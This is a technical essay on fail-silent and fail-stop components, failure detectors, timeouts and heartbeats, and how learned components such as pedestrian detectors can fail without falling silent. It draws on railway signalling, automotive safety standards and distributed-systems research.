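# Detecting the failure of learned components from missing outputs

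## What does it mean for a component to fail silent?

A fail-silent component delivers either a correct output or no output. Engineers build railway signalling and other safety-critical equipment around such components because a missing output is easy to notice. When an expected message doesn't arrive, neighbouring components treat the sender as failed. The design suits conventional computers and electrical equipment, but many systems now also contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data. A learned component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, can keep delivering outputs on schedule when they are wrong.

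The European Train Control System (ETCS) is one example. On lines with radio signalling, a trackside computer called the radio block centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a given point. The on-board computer then checks for further messages, and it can react to their absence without anyone on board knowing whether a radio mast or a computer has broken. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT*, an entry in the European rail agency's documentation, defines the limit as the maximum time without a safe message before the train reacts. *Online Verification of Control Parameter Calculations in Communication Based Train Control System* (2011) models a similar system in which the train brakes after five seconds without any signal. The European Railway Agency's drivers' handbook, *Degraded situations (DEG)*, lists three possible reactions to an overdue message: a train trip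 (an emergency stop), ordinary braking, or no reaction. If the train brakes to a standstill and still has no new authority, its old authority shrinks to the spot where it stands, and the driver may not go on until the signaller agrees.

A missing message is informative only where a message was due. The handbook exempts "radio holes", known stretches without coverage, from the time limit. The problem is worse with older equipment such as the German PZB system, which influences a train only at certain points along the track, so having no events is normal. *Scaling a Blockchain-based Railway Control System Prototype for Mainline Railways* (2021) points out that an absence of events then indicates safety if all the parts work, but danger if one is broken. For a computerised version, it proposes a periodic "alive check" that the train starts itself, stopping if the check fails.

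### Faults, errors and kinds of failure

Specialists in dependable computing distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech often treats as the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. Suppose a memory cell in the radio block centre is defective. The defect is a fault, which stays dormant until a program uses the cell. Once the cell holds a wrong digit of a train's position, the centre contains an error. The error has no effect if the program overwrites the digit before using it. But if the centre sends the train a wrong movement authority as a result, the centre has failed, and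 its failure is an external fault for the train.

A centre that sends nothing has failed too, since trains need its messages. It has merely failed in a way that trains can handle. How well a receiver can handle a failure depends on what arrives, and the main kinds, which Kuz and Heiser (2020), in *Fault Tolerance*, list for computers on a network, run roughly from easy to hard:

| Kind of failure | What the receiver gets | What the receiver has to cope with |
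|---|---|---|
| Crash | Correct outputs up to some moment, then none | A permanent gap; everything before it was right |
| Omission | Some expected outputs, with others missing | A gap that may close again, so one missing message proves little |
| Late output | Correct content after its deadline | Content that may be too old to use |
| Value failure | An output on time with wrong content | No clue in the timing; only a comparison or a plausibility check can help |
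| Byzantine failure | Different symptoms for different observers | Other receivers that hold conflicting evidence |

Kinds of failure that are harder to handle require more copies of a program. If failed copies simply stop, Kuz and Heiser explain, k + 1 copies survive k failures, because the one remaining copy is correct. If failed copies can produce arbitrary answers, a system needs 2k + 1, so that k + 1 correct copies can outvote k wrong ones that happen to agree. If the copies must also reach agreement among themselves while faulty ones send conflicting unsigned messages, the system needs 3k + 1. Surviving a single failure therefore takes two, three and four copies in these three cases.

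Besides timing and content, Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signaled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignaled ones. A wrong value is far less dangerous with a warning than without one. They also count a stuck output as a form of halting. A camera that keeps repeating its last frame has halted in this sense, but a receiver that checks only for missing frames will not detect the failure.

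### Fail-stop and fail-silent

*Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) defines the strictest form of the idea, the fail-stop processor, which has three properties. Under the Halt on Failure Property, the processor halts instead of making an erroneous state change that other processors could see. Under the Failure Status Property, any other processor can detect that it has failed and therefore halted. Under the Stable Storage Property, a predefined part of its storage survives every failure unaltered and stays readable to other processors, while the rest is lost.

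Schneider wanted all three for practical reasons. Halting keeps bad data from spreading, but it also stops work that other parts depend on, sometimes against a deadline. Another processor has to take over, so it must be able to detect that the first has halted and determine how far the task had got. An application that needs N fail-stop processors can run on N + f and tolerate f failures, provided that its programs save enough of their state as they go. Schneider acknowledged that this is an ideal. No finite amount of hardware can guarantee it, since enough failures at once would disable whatever checks for errors, and most real processors were not even good approximations. Engineers come closer by making several processors check one another.

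Failing silent is a weaker property than fail-stop. *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems* (Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues, 1996) describes a fail-silent node as a self-checking one that either functions correctly or stops after it detects an internal failure. This resembles Schneider's halting property without the other two, since the node leaves no readable record and nothing guarantees that its neighbours can detect the halt. The difference matters most in an asynchronous system, where message delays have no upper limit. Sabel and Marzullo (1994) point out that fail-stop cannot exist there, because no process can reliably detect that another has crashed. A node could still fall silent, but its neighbours could not tell whether it had crashed or was only slow. Practical designs therefore add a timeout, a limit on how long the receiver waits.

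Definitions of "fail-silent" differ. Kuz and Heiser use the term for a server that has halted without its clients knowing. Avižienis and colleagues use "fail-stop" for any system that fails only by halting, and "fail-silent" for the subgroup that halts by sending nothing. They apply such labels when a system's failures are of the stated kind "to an acceptable extent", so failing silent is a matter of degree. The degree depends on how many internal errors the component's own checks catch.

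A component can also stop working without falling silent, as happened on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, which Carrone (2016) describes in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*. The rocket carried two identical units for measuring its attitude, one active and one on standby. In each, the software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer too small to hold it. The active unit declared a failure and stopped supplying attitude data, but it sent a diagnostic bit pattern that the main computer read as flight data. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had stopped for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The nozzles swung to their limits, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence. The active unit was not fail-silent, because after detecting the error it still sent output that could pass for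 data.

When a component does fail silent, the rest of the system benefits greatly. A receiver needs only one rule, for when nothing arrives, and its designers can leave out the open-ended list of wrong things that might arrive. Schneider similarly noted that programmers no longer have to cope with arbitrary behaviour and corrupted state. However, the sender must now recognise its own errors before they get out. Brasileiro (1995), in *Constructing fail-controlled nodes for distributed systems*, observes that designers have built distributed systems on the assumption that the hardware fails in a well-defined way, which conventional hardware may not do. If the assumption is false, a receiver built to handle only absence will act on a wrong value as readily as on a right one.

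### Safe states and the other "fail-" words

Whether a system is safe when one of its components goes silent depends on whether the system can reach a safe state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) defines a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. A train at rest is usually in a safe state, but an aircraft that has lost its controls in mid-flight is not.

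Stolte and colleagues classify systems by whether they remain safe and keep functioning after a given combination of faults f. They set o(f) to 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its specified function, to 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide the function, and to −1 if it is not in a safe state. If the function continues, they compare the performance still available with the nominal performance, which is the level expected of a fault-free system.

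| Term | o(f) | Specified function | Available performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | Continues | At least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | Continues | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | 0 | Stops, in a well-defined condition | None needed |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | No safe state | Not considered |

In one example, electronics alone set a car's steering angle, using two motors, A and B, on the steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism stops it from applying torque, which makes motor A fail-safe. If motor B can supply the whole required range of torque, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B is too weak even for that, the car is unsafe even though motor A shut down correctly. Each label holds only for particular faults, and a single combination of faults that the designers did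 not cover is enough to invalidate a label for the whole system.

Stolte and colleagues left "fail-silent" out of the table because the literature does not separate it sharply from "fail-safe", and because they find it hard to imagine a component with no output at all, since the sudden absence of a normally continuous output also carries information. The second reason is sound, but it is hardly an argument against the concept, since the on-board computer of an ETCS train uses exactly that information.

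Their complaint about usage is easier to accept. Many of the publications they surveyed use these words without defining them, and the definitions that exist conflict. Kopetz, a textbook author, calls a system fail-operational if it keeps up a minimal level of service after a failure, whereas Blanke and co-authors require that its performance not change. Möller and Hansson report that "fail-safe" is used for a system designed not to fail. Carré says on one page that a fail-silent component continues in a degraded mode, and ten pages later that it stops operating. Kopetz's broad sense is more convenient for a vehicle that has to keep steering until it can stop, so from here on "fail-operational" means that a system continues its essential function after a failure, at full or reduced performance.

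Some equipment reaches its safe state without a receiver having to notice that a signal is missing. Carrone describes this principle, "de-energize-to-trip", for the protection systems of particle accelerators, where loss of power or a broken circuit brings about the safe state by itself. For instance, a current may hold a switch closed against a spring, so that any interruption opens the switch and shuts the machine down. Similarly, a train's emergency brake must apply automatically if the train separates, according to iTeh's *EN 14198:2026* (2026), a catalogue summary of a European brake standard. Software can do something similar by storing the safe response in advance. The hospital guidance system in *A Pathophysiological Model-Driven Communication for Dynamic Distributed Medical Best Practice Guidance Systems* (2016) must queue general assessment as a safe state to fall back on if communication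 fails before it can move a stroke case into the state for clot-dissolving therapy.

All these arrangements respond to a loss of current or messages. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that railway safety engineering assumes random, independent failures with known statistical limits, and that an attacker who sends plausible data can create an unsafe state that looks valid. The safeguards don't trigger because the current still flows and the messages still arrive. A learned component can produce plausible but wrong data without an attacker.

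### Platform failure and model error

A learned component can fail in two ways. A platform failure occurs when the hardware or supporting software that runs the model fails. A model error occurs when an intact model on working hardware computes a wrong output.

Suppose the graphics processor behind a car's pedestrian detector hangs. The list of detected pedestrians stops reaching the planner, the part of the system that plans the car's path, and the planner can detect the gap just as the train detects a missing radio message. Other platform failures are harder to detect this way, since a corrupted memory cell may change a number in the list without stopping it, but these faults are common to all computers. Now suppose the hardware is sound but the network misses a child in a dark coat. The list arrives on time and in the right format, but without the child. If no one else is there, the list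 is empty, and the planner cannot distinguish it from the list for an empty road. The PZB system has the same ambiguity, but here an alive check cannot resolve it, because the detector is still running normally.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is meant to do, so the missed child counts as a failure even though the network computed exactly what its parameters prescribe. They apply this standard even where the behaviour complies with the written specification, and concede that such failures can be disputed. Stolte and colleagues explain that, among automotive standards, ISO 26262 deals with internal faults, while ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise from insufficient specification or from the limits of a technology. Their own definitions of fail-safe and related terms assume that the designers have already dealt fully with those limits. A model error on working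 hardware falls under ISO 21448, so the established definitions of failing safely do not cover it. Such an error can become a missing output only if the model's own measure of confidence or a separate monitor first flags the output as doubtful.

The term "silent failure" has two nearly opposite meanings. Avižienis and colleagues use it when a component delivers nothing, which is what a fail-silent component is supposed to do. People who work with software and machine learning usually mean a wrong output delivered without warning, which in the older terms is an unsignaled content failure. From here on, "silent failure" has only this second meaning. A pedestrian detector that sends nothing after its processor hangs has therefore failed silent, but reporting an empty road when a child is on it is a silent failure.

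## How do other components tell that one has stopped?

A component that stops sends no notice, so other components have to compare the messages they receive with a schedule. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000) describe the usual arrangement in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*. The sender transmits heartbeats, which are messages sent at regular intervals to show that it is running. Each time one arrives, the receiver starts a timer of fixed length, called the timeout. If the timer expires before a newer heartbeat arrives, the receiver "suspects" the sender, the usual term for treating it as crashed, until a later heartbeat arrives. The timer and this rule form a simple failure detector, the mechanism by which one component decides that another has stopped.

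A heartbeat shows only that the code that sends it is running. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector runs its neural network in one thread and sends heartbeats from another. If the network's thread hangs, the heartbeats continue. Designers can avoid this by using the detector's output as the heartbeat. The detector sends its list of pedestrians every 50 milliseconds, even when the list is empty, so a hung network produces a gap. The timeout must then allow for variation in the network's running time.

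### Missing, repeated and stale messages

A timer detects only gaps between messages. To catch other faults, the sender includes a sequence counter that goes up by one with each message. If the receiver gets the same number twice, the message is a repeat, perhaps because a buffer has stopped updating. A jump from 7 to 9 means that one message is missing, and a return to zero means that the sender has restarted. A timer can miss a restart, because a detector that crashes and recovers within 100 ms leaves too short a gap to trigger a 160 ms timeout, even though it may have lost its record of where each pedestrian was a moment ago. For components that recover in this way, *On the Quality of Service of Crash-Recovery Failure Detectors* adds the proportion of failures detected to the usual measures of a failure detector's quality.

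A counter gives the order of messages but not their age. If a congested queue delays every message by 300 ms, they still arrive evenly and in sequence. If each message also carries a timestamp, the receiver can subtract it from the time on its own clock and reject any message older than a set limit.

The counter and the timestamp cover only the part of the chain after the point where software adds them. Suppose the camera's driver stops refreshing its image buffer, so the neural network receives the same picture repeatedly. The network still computes a list from it in every cycle, and the communication software adds a new counter value and the current time. The planner then receives a new message carrying a stale signal, one whose content is older than the planner may safely use.

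| What happens | Timeout | Counter | Time of sending | Time of exposure, stamped by the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message is missing | Expires if the gap lasts | Shows the gap once another message arrives | Nothing to read | Nothing to read |
| An old message repeats on schedule | No reaction | Shows the repetition | Shows the growing age | Shows the growing age |
| A new message carries a frozen image | No reaction | No reaction | No reaction | Shows the growing age |

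The exposure time helps only if every processing step keeps it with the picture. Without it, software can compare successive images. Noise in a working sensor normally changes at least a few pixels, so two identical images suggest a freeze. This comparison works badly on the network's output, because its lists are also identical while the road stays empty.

### How long to wait

The longer the timeout, the farther a car travels before other components react to a crashed detector. For example, a detector might send its pedestrian list every 50 ms, with each list taking 5 ms to arrive and a timeout of 160 ms (three periods plus a 10 ms margin). In the worst case, the detector crashes just after sending a list. That list arrives 5 ms later and starts the timer, which expires 165 ms after the crash. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car travels about 5 m in that time. If the detector crashes just before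 the next list is due, detection takes only about 115 ms.

The planner's information is older than that. If the network takes 40 ms to process an image, the last list describes a scene that is already 45 ms old when the list arrives and 205 ms old when the timer expires. By then, the car has moved about 6 m since the camera took the picture.

A shorter timeout would cut these distances but cause more false alarms. According to Chen and colleagues, the average time between false alarms is η/p_S, where η is the interval between heartbeats and p_S is the probability that a false suspicion begins at any given check. Suppose the network loses one message in 1,000, independently. A false alarm begins when one message arrives and the next three are lost, so p_S is 0.999 × 0.001³, or about one in a billion. With a heartbeat every 50 ms, the average time between false alarms is then 50 million seconds,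 or about 14,000 hours. With a timeout of two periods plus the margin, two losses in a row are enough, and the average falls to about 14 hours. The third period delays detection by 50 ms, or 1.5 m of travel, and makes false alarms a thousand times rarer. Even so, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day would have about seven false alarms a day.

Real losses tend to come in bursts, because a loose connector or a source of interference affects several messages in a row. Suppose the overall loss rate is still one in 1,000, and let r be the probability that a message is lost when the previous one was lost. The chance per message that a false alarm begins is then 0.001 × (1 − r) × r² if the alarm requires three misses in a row, and 0.001 × (1 − r) × r if it requires two.

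| r, the chance that another loss follows a loss | Average time between false alarms, two misses | Average time between false alarms, three misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent losses) | 14 hours | 14,000 hours |
| 0.1 | 9 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 0.5 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |

The usual loss statistic is the same in all three rows, so an engineer cannot use it to determine which one applies. The benefit of waiting for another message also shrinks, from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of two. For this reason, Chen and colleagues' analysis requires heartbeats to be further apart than some minimum, which depends on the system, because closer heartbeats do not behave independently. Sending heartbeats more often to detect failures sooner can therefore make the estimate of false alarms unreliable. *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (2003) examines their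 measures for networks where this condition fails.

Another remedy is to send every message twice over separate links. Desai and Punnekkat's *Enhancing Fault Detection in Time Sensitive Networks using Machine Learning* describes an Ethernet standard, 802.1CB, that does this by numbering and duplicating each frame. If each link independently loses one frame in 1,000, both copies are lost only once in a million. However, Desai and Punnekkat criticise the standard for its lack of fault detection. A receiver that keeps whichever copy comes first still gets a complete stream after one link has died, so nobody notices that the margin against false alarms is gone.

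### A slow component and a dead one

This arithmetic assumes that engineers know roughly how long messages take. In an asynchronous system, where delays have no upper limit, no timeout is safe. Suppose a receiver suspects a component after ten seconds of silence. The component may have crashed, or it may be working but its next message takes eleven seconds. The receiver has the same evidence in both cases, so it must react the same way, and in the second case it is wrong. A longer timeout doesn't solve this, because a message can always take longer than the timeout allows. A receiver that never suspects any component avoids this mistake but misses every crash.

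Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, turned this dilemma into a theory by allowing failure detectors to make mistakes and asking which mistakes an application can tolerate. They describe a detector by two properties. Completeness concerns crashes that it must catch. Under strong completeness, every working process eventually suspects every crashed process for good; under weak completeness, at least one working process does. Accuracy concerns false suspicions:

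- Strong accuracy: no process comes under suspicion before it crashes.
- Weak accuracy: at least one working process never comes under suspicion.
- Eventual strong accuracy: after some time, no working process suspects another working process.
- Eventual weak accuracy: after some time, at least one working process is free of suspicion by the others.

The two kinds of completeness and four kinds of accuracy give eight classes of detector. Neither property is much use alone, since a detector that always suspects every component is perfectly complete.

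For practical systems, Chandra and Toueg outline a detector that drops its suspicion of a process when a heartbeat arrives from it, then lengthens the timeout to make the same mistake less likely. If delays have a limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the mistakes end, but without a limit the mistakes may continue forever.

A car cannot rely on this method, because every extension adds to the distance it travels before detecting a failure. Its designers have to fix the detection time first and then keep delays within it, for instance by reserving a network slot for each sender. The theory is still useful to them because it shows what they are assuming. If a delay exceeds its supposed limit, the failure detector will treat a working component as failed.

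### Measuring a failure detector

Chandra and Toueg's definition of completeness requires only that a crash be detected "eventually", which is too vague for an application with deadlines. Chen and colleagues point out that a detector that reacts an hour after a crash satisfies this definition. They propose three main measures instead. Detection time runs from the crash to the start of the permanent suspicion. Mistake recurrence time runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next. Mistake duration is how long a false suspicion lasts.

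Engineers can calculate other quantities from these, such as the query accuracy probability, the chance that the detector is right about a working component at a random moment. A detector can score well on this measure and still make frequent mistakes. Chen and colleagues compare a detector that is repeatedly right for 12 time units and then wrong for 4 with one that is right for 3 and then wrong for 1. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. In the car, a false alarm after three independent losses usually lasts only 40 ms, until the next list arrives, so the detector is right more than 99.99% of the time even if such alarms come every hour. But if each alarm makes the car brake hard, its passengers will go through that every hour.

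The simple timer can also be slow to detect a crash. Its worst-case detection time is the timeout plus the longest message delay, which in many systems is orders of magnitude above the average delay. If the detector's last list before a crash takes 200 ms to arrive instead of 5 ms, the planner takes 360 ms to detect the crash.

Chen and colleagues remove this dependence with "freshness points". The receiver sets one for each heartbeat by adding a fixed allowance δ to the time the heartbeat is due to be sent. If neither that heartbeat nor a later one has arrived by then, the receiver begins to suspect the sender. A late heartbeat no longer postpones the deadline for the next, so detection never takes longer than δ + η. With δ at 115 ms and η at 50 ms, the limit for the car is 165 ms. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the network, no other detector with the same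 heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time has a higher query accuracy probability.

They also calculate the detector's settings from an application's requirements. In their example, the application needs to detect a crash within 30 seconds, have no more than one false alarm a month on average, and correct false alarms within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. Their procedure gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and an allowance of 20.03 seconds. If the network behaves differently at busy and quiet hours, the detector can re-estimate losses and delays from recent heartbeats and adjust both settings.

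Freshness points in their basic form need synchronised clocks, because the receiver has to follow the sender's schedule on its own clock. A plain timeout doesn't, since it measures a short interval on one clock. If that clock runs fast or slow by 100 parts per million, a 160 ms timeout is off by only 16 microseconds. Timestamp checks are much more sensitive to clock error. If the planner accepts data up to 100 ms old and its clock is 30 ms behind the camera's, it will accept images that are 130 ms old. At 30 m/s, the car moves 0.9 m in the extra 30 ms. If clock synchronisation fails, stale data can therefore look fresh to every receiver whose clock is behind the sender's.

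A timeout gives only a yes-or-no answer, although silence becomes more suspicious gradually. Hayashibara (2004), in *Accrual Failure Detectors*, a doctoral thesis, deals with detectors that supply a rising level of suspicion instead. The best known is the phi accrual detector, which calculates

φ(t) = −log₁₀ P_later(t − T_last)

where t is the present time, T_last is the arrival time of the last heartbeat, and P_later(x) is the estimated probability that the next heartbeat comes more than x after the last. The detector usually estimates P_later by fitting a normal distribution to recent intervals. If the estimate is right, suspecting the sender at φ = 1 is a mistake in about 10% of cases, at φ = 2 in 1%, and at φ = 3 in 0.1%. One application can thus start warming up a backup at a low value of φ while another switches over only at a high one.

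φ is only as accurate as the fitted distribution. Suppose intervals average 50 ms with a standard deviation of 5 ms. After 80 ms of silence, a normal distribution gives φ = 9, or a one-in-a-billion chance that a working sender would be silent this long. But if the network loses one message in 1,000, a working sender will appear silent for 80 ms at least that often, so φ should be no more than 3.

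### Why peers must agree

When a receiver gets no messages, the fault may lie in its own connection. SWIM, a protocol that Das, Gupta and Motivala published in 2002 for large groups of computers, addresses this with indirect probes. In each round, every member picks another at random and sends it a short request for a reply. If no reply comes in time, the member asks several others to probe the same target and pass on any answer. It marks the target as suspected only if this also fails. Members spread the suspicion by attaching notes to ordinary probe traffic, and the target can still refute it before they remove it from the group. In a large group of any size, a crashed member is first probed after about 1.6 rounds on average, and the load on each member stays constant as the group grows. If every member sent heartbeats to every other, a group of 1,000 would need 999,000 messages per round.

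Indirect probes make false suspicions rarer, but two members can still disagree for a while. In a car, for example, a backup computer may take over the brakes when the primary computer fails. If only the link between the two computers breaks, the backup suspects the primary while the brakes still receive the primary's commands. If the backup then acts on its own suspicion, the brakes will get two sets of commands from two working computers. *Quorum-Based Perfect Failure Detection Service* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2009) lists primary/backup systems of this kind among those that rely on failure detection that is never wrong.

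Processes can bring their lists of suspects closer to agreement by exchanging them. In Chandra and Toueg's procedure, each process regularly sends its list to all the others. A receiver adds the names to its own list and removes the sender, whose message shows that it was running. If one working process permanently suspects a crashed one, every other working process eventually does too, so the exchange turns weak completeness into strong completeness. The lists may still differ at any given moment.

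The Isis system, which Chandra and Toueg cite, forced any wrongly suspected process to crash. Every suspicion therefore became true, and the detector appeared to applications to make no mistakes. Seen from outside, this brings a component closer to fail-stop behaviour, but each false alarm shuts down a working component. In a car with two computers, the first false alarm would leave no spare.

The most careful solution is consensus, in which all working processes agree on one proposed value, such as the name of the new primary. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic method can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash. The obstacle is again that a process cannot tell whether another has crashed or is only slow. Chandra and Toueg showed that a failure detector removes this obstacle, because a process waits for another's message only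 until it arrives or the detector suspects the sender. Weak completeness and eventual weak accuracy are enough, provided that a majority of processes keep working. If the detector does not meet these conditions, the processes may never reach a decision, but they never reach conflicting ones. Mistaken timeouts can therefore only delay or prevent a decision, although a vehicle may have little time to spare.

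The majority requirement also rules out the two-computer arrangement, because neither computer is a majority if the link between them breaks. With three, the two that can still exchange messages can continue, and the third must not act alone.

### Supervision in cars

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, supervises messages separately from the programs that produce them. Its end-to-end protection covers the messages. The sender's software adds a counter and a checksum to each message. The checksum also covers an identifier for the message type, so that a receiver will not mistake a steering message for a braking message. The receiver recalculates the checksum and compares the counter with the previous one. It can then tell whether a message is correct, corrupted, repeated or out of sequence, and whether new data has failed to arrive.

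In Profile 1, one of several AUTOSAR message formats, the counter has four bits and runs from 0 to 14, so after exactly 15 consecutive losses the next message carries the value the receiver expects. If messages are sent every 50 ms, that message arrives 800 ms after the last one received. A timeout of 160 ms expires long before then, so the counter and the timeout each make up for a weakness of the other. "End-to-end" protection covers only the path from the sender's software to the receiver's, so a frozen camera image passes every check, because the sender computes a valid checksum over the list that the network derived from the old image.

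Inside a control unit, AUTOSAR's Watchdog Manager supervises the programs themselves. Developers place checkpoints in the code, and each checkpoint reports to the manager when the program reaches it. The manager supports three kinds of check, which for a pedestrian detector might look as follows:

| Kind of supervision | What the manager checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | How often the program reaches a checkpoint in a set time | Between 18 and 22 lists per second |
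| Deadline | The time between two checkpoints | From image to list in 15 to 45 ms |
| Logical | The order of checkpoints | The plausibility check comes after the network and before sending |

Alive supervision catches a program that has hung or that runs too often. A deadline check that runs only when the program reaches the second checkpoint will miss a program that never gets there, so it needs alive supervision alongside it. Logical supervision catches a program that skips a step. If violations persist beyond a set tolerance, the manager stops resetting a separate hardware timer, the watchdog, which then restarts the processor. This is the same heartbeat and timeout method, used on a single circuit board. These checks establish that the detector ran on time and in the right order, but they can't detect a wrong list, because the program follows the same steps whether the list is right or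 wrong.

### Neural networks and the choice of timeout

Deadlines are harder to set for programs whose running time varies. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that, because modern hardware uses caches, pipelines and layered memory, most runs take about the usual time but a few take much longer. Engineers struggle to find a firm upper limit, and a cautious estimate makes the system allow time for delays that almost never happen. Neural networks make the problem harder. Deeper networks are usually more accurate but need more computation, and graphics processors work most efficiently on large batches of images, whereas a vehicle needs an answer for each image at once. Running part of the network in a remote data centre reduces the load on the vehicle's processor but makes the delay depend on a communication network.

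An average and a standard deviation give little information about such a tail. Suppose a network takes 30 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 5 ms. If running times followed a normal distribution, a run would exceed 55 ms about once in 3.5 million. Chen and colleagues use an inequality that holds for any distribution, but it only limits such runs to 3.8% of the total. The true share lies between the two, and engineers have to find it by measuring the network on the hardware it will run on, under the load it will share.

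Late lists also make false alarms more frequent than estimated. In the car's example, suppose that one list in 100 comes more than 10 ms late, which uses up the timeout's margin. Two losses followed by one late list now raise an alarm. The average time between false alarms falls from 14,000 hours to about 1,260, even though the network loses no more messages. If an overheated processor makes several lists late in a row, the average falls further, for the same reason as with bursts of loss.

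Xu and colleagues suggest accepting some missed deadlines and stating which patterns are tolerable. A rule can limit the number of consecutive misses or require a program to meet at least m of any k consecutive deadlines. The car's timeout resembles a limit of two consecutive misses. It would never trigger if the detector delivered only every third list, because each arrival restarts the timer. A rule requiring, for example, eight lists out of ten would detect this failure within half a second.

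### Timeouts that are themselves learned

If delays follow complicated patterns, a model fitted to past delays might set a better deadline than a fixed rule. Li and Marin tried this in *Towards Implementing ML-Based Failure Detectors* (2022) with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of neural network for sequences. The LSTM predicts when the next heartbeat will arrive, and the receiver suspects that the sender has failed if the heartbeat is later than predicted. Their prototype did well on accuracy and detection time on real traces, but needed more computing time than conventional detectors.

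Ren (2024) rebuilt this detector in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Using Machine Learning for Accelerating the Detection Time of Unreliable Failure Detectors*. Ren's version is trained to favour late predictions and adds a margin based on recent errors. Raising the degree of overestimation involved the same trade-off as lengthening an ordinary timeout. It cut false suspicions from 24,122 to 6,818 but increased missed failures from 7,551 to 12,473.

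An earlier Chalmers thesis, *When Crash Fault Tolerance Meets Machine Learning* (Häger and Köre, 2022), detected failures by using a model to classify each computer as working or crashed. The model's inputs include the time since the computer last replied and the number of message exchanges that other computers have completed since then. The second input helps distinguish one slow computer from a slow network. The best model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), cut detection time by up to 86.6% compared with a conventional detector and made no more mistakes.

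Ren repeated this work after correcting a data leak, a flaw that makes a model look better than it is by giving it information from outside the training data. Only part of the advantage remained. Learned detectors made fewer mistakes than conventional ones when they had to decide within two seconds, but individual learned models did worse when detection took more than five seconds. At a mistake rate of one false alarm in 14 hours, the random forest needed about two-thirds of the conventional detector's time, while three other models, including a neural network, needed about five times as long. A combination of learned and conventional detectors did well over the whole range.

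The learned detectors also lack completeness, because a classifier can go on labelling a crashed computer as working, whereas a timer always expires if nothing arrives. Ren therefore added a conventional detector as a fallback that overrides the model. This combination is sensible because the model can shorten the wait in familiar conditions, while the fallback ensures that every crash is eventually suspected.

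There is little evidence for even this limited role. Ren and the earlier thesis used the same records, which came from eight very stable computers over a few weeks. Both simulated crashes by ignoring a computer's messages from a chosen moment on. Ren warns that the results do not carry over to real environments where working computers are sometimes slow to reply. A failure detector is most likely to be wrong in those conditions.

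## How are conventional computers made to stop when they fail?

A failure detector helps only if a failed computer stops sending outputs, and an ordinary computer often doesn't. If radiation flips one bit in a processor, the processor usually goes on executing instructions and sending results. Suppose a computer that controls a car's brakes calculates a force of 4,000 newtons, and a flipped bit changes this to 1,952. The new number is plausible, so a check on the permitted range would accept it.

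The computer can keep a wrong number from reaching the brakes only if it detects the error before sending the number, so it has to check every output first. The check requires information that the fault has not corrupted, which most commonly comes from a second copy of the same calculation.

### Schneider's k-fail-stop processor

Schneider showed how to make a group of ordinary computers behave like one fail-stop processor unless more than k of them fail. In this "k-fail-stop processor", k + 1 computers each run a copy of the program, and another 2k + 1 each hold a copy of its stable storage, the part of memory that other processors can read. An error inside a program copy stays invisible to the outside until that copy tries to write to the storage, so the check takes place there:

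1. Each program copy sends its write request to all the storage computers. It uses an agreement protocol, which ensures that all working storage computers receive the same requests even if the sender is faulty.
2. Each storage computer waits for a fixed time δ, long enough for the protocol to deliver every request that a working copy has made.
3. If it then holds exactly one request from each of the k + 1 copies, and all are identical, it writes the value.
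4. Otherwise it sets a variable called *failed* to true, refuses all later writes and sends "halt" to every program copy. A copy halts once k + 1 storage computers have told it to.

The program copies need synchronised clocks so that working copies make the same request at the same time. Any other processor can read the storage by querying all the storage computers and accepting a value that k + 1 of them return. It checks whether the processor has halted by reading *failed* in the same way.

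For k = 1, the design needs two program copies, A and B, and three storage computers, or five computers in all. (Schneider gives the total as 3k + 1, which would be four, but the parts add up to 3k + 2.) If the brake program runs on such a processor, these are some of the possible failures:

| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| A requests 1,952 and B requests 4,000 | The storage computers write neither value and halt both copies |
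| A crashes and sends nothing | Only B's request arrives within δ, so B halts too |
| One storage computer alters its data | The other two still return the right value, and work continues |
| One storage computer sends "halt" for no reason | A and B ignore it, because they need the message from two |
| A and B both request 1,952 | The storage computers accept the wrong value |

In the first case, the storage computers can detect that one copy is wrong but cannot identify which, so a working computer stops along with the faulty one. Schneider suggests that halted computers run diagnostic tests and return to service if they pass.

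The alternative is to run 2k + 1 copies to survive k failures and let the majority decide. For an application that needs N processors and must survive one failure, voting takes 3N computers. The fail-stop design takes 2(N + 1) for the program copies, plus as few as three for storage if all the fail-stop processors can share them. The minimum total, 2N + 5, is less than 3N when N exceeds five. However, voting continues without interruption after a failure, whereas a fail-stop design loses time while another processor takes over. Schneider warns that this delay may rule out the fail-stop design where deadlines are tight.

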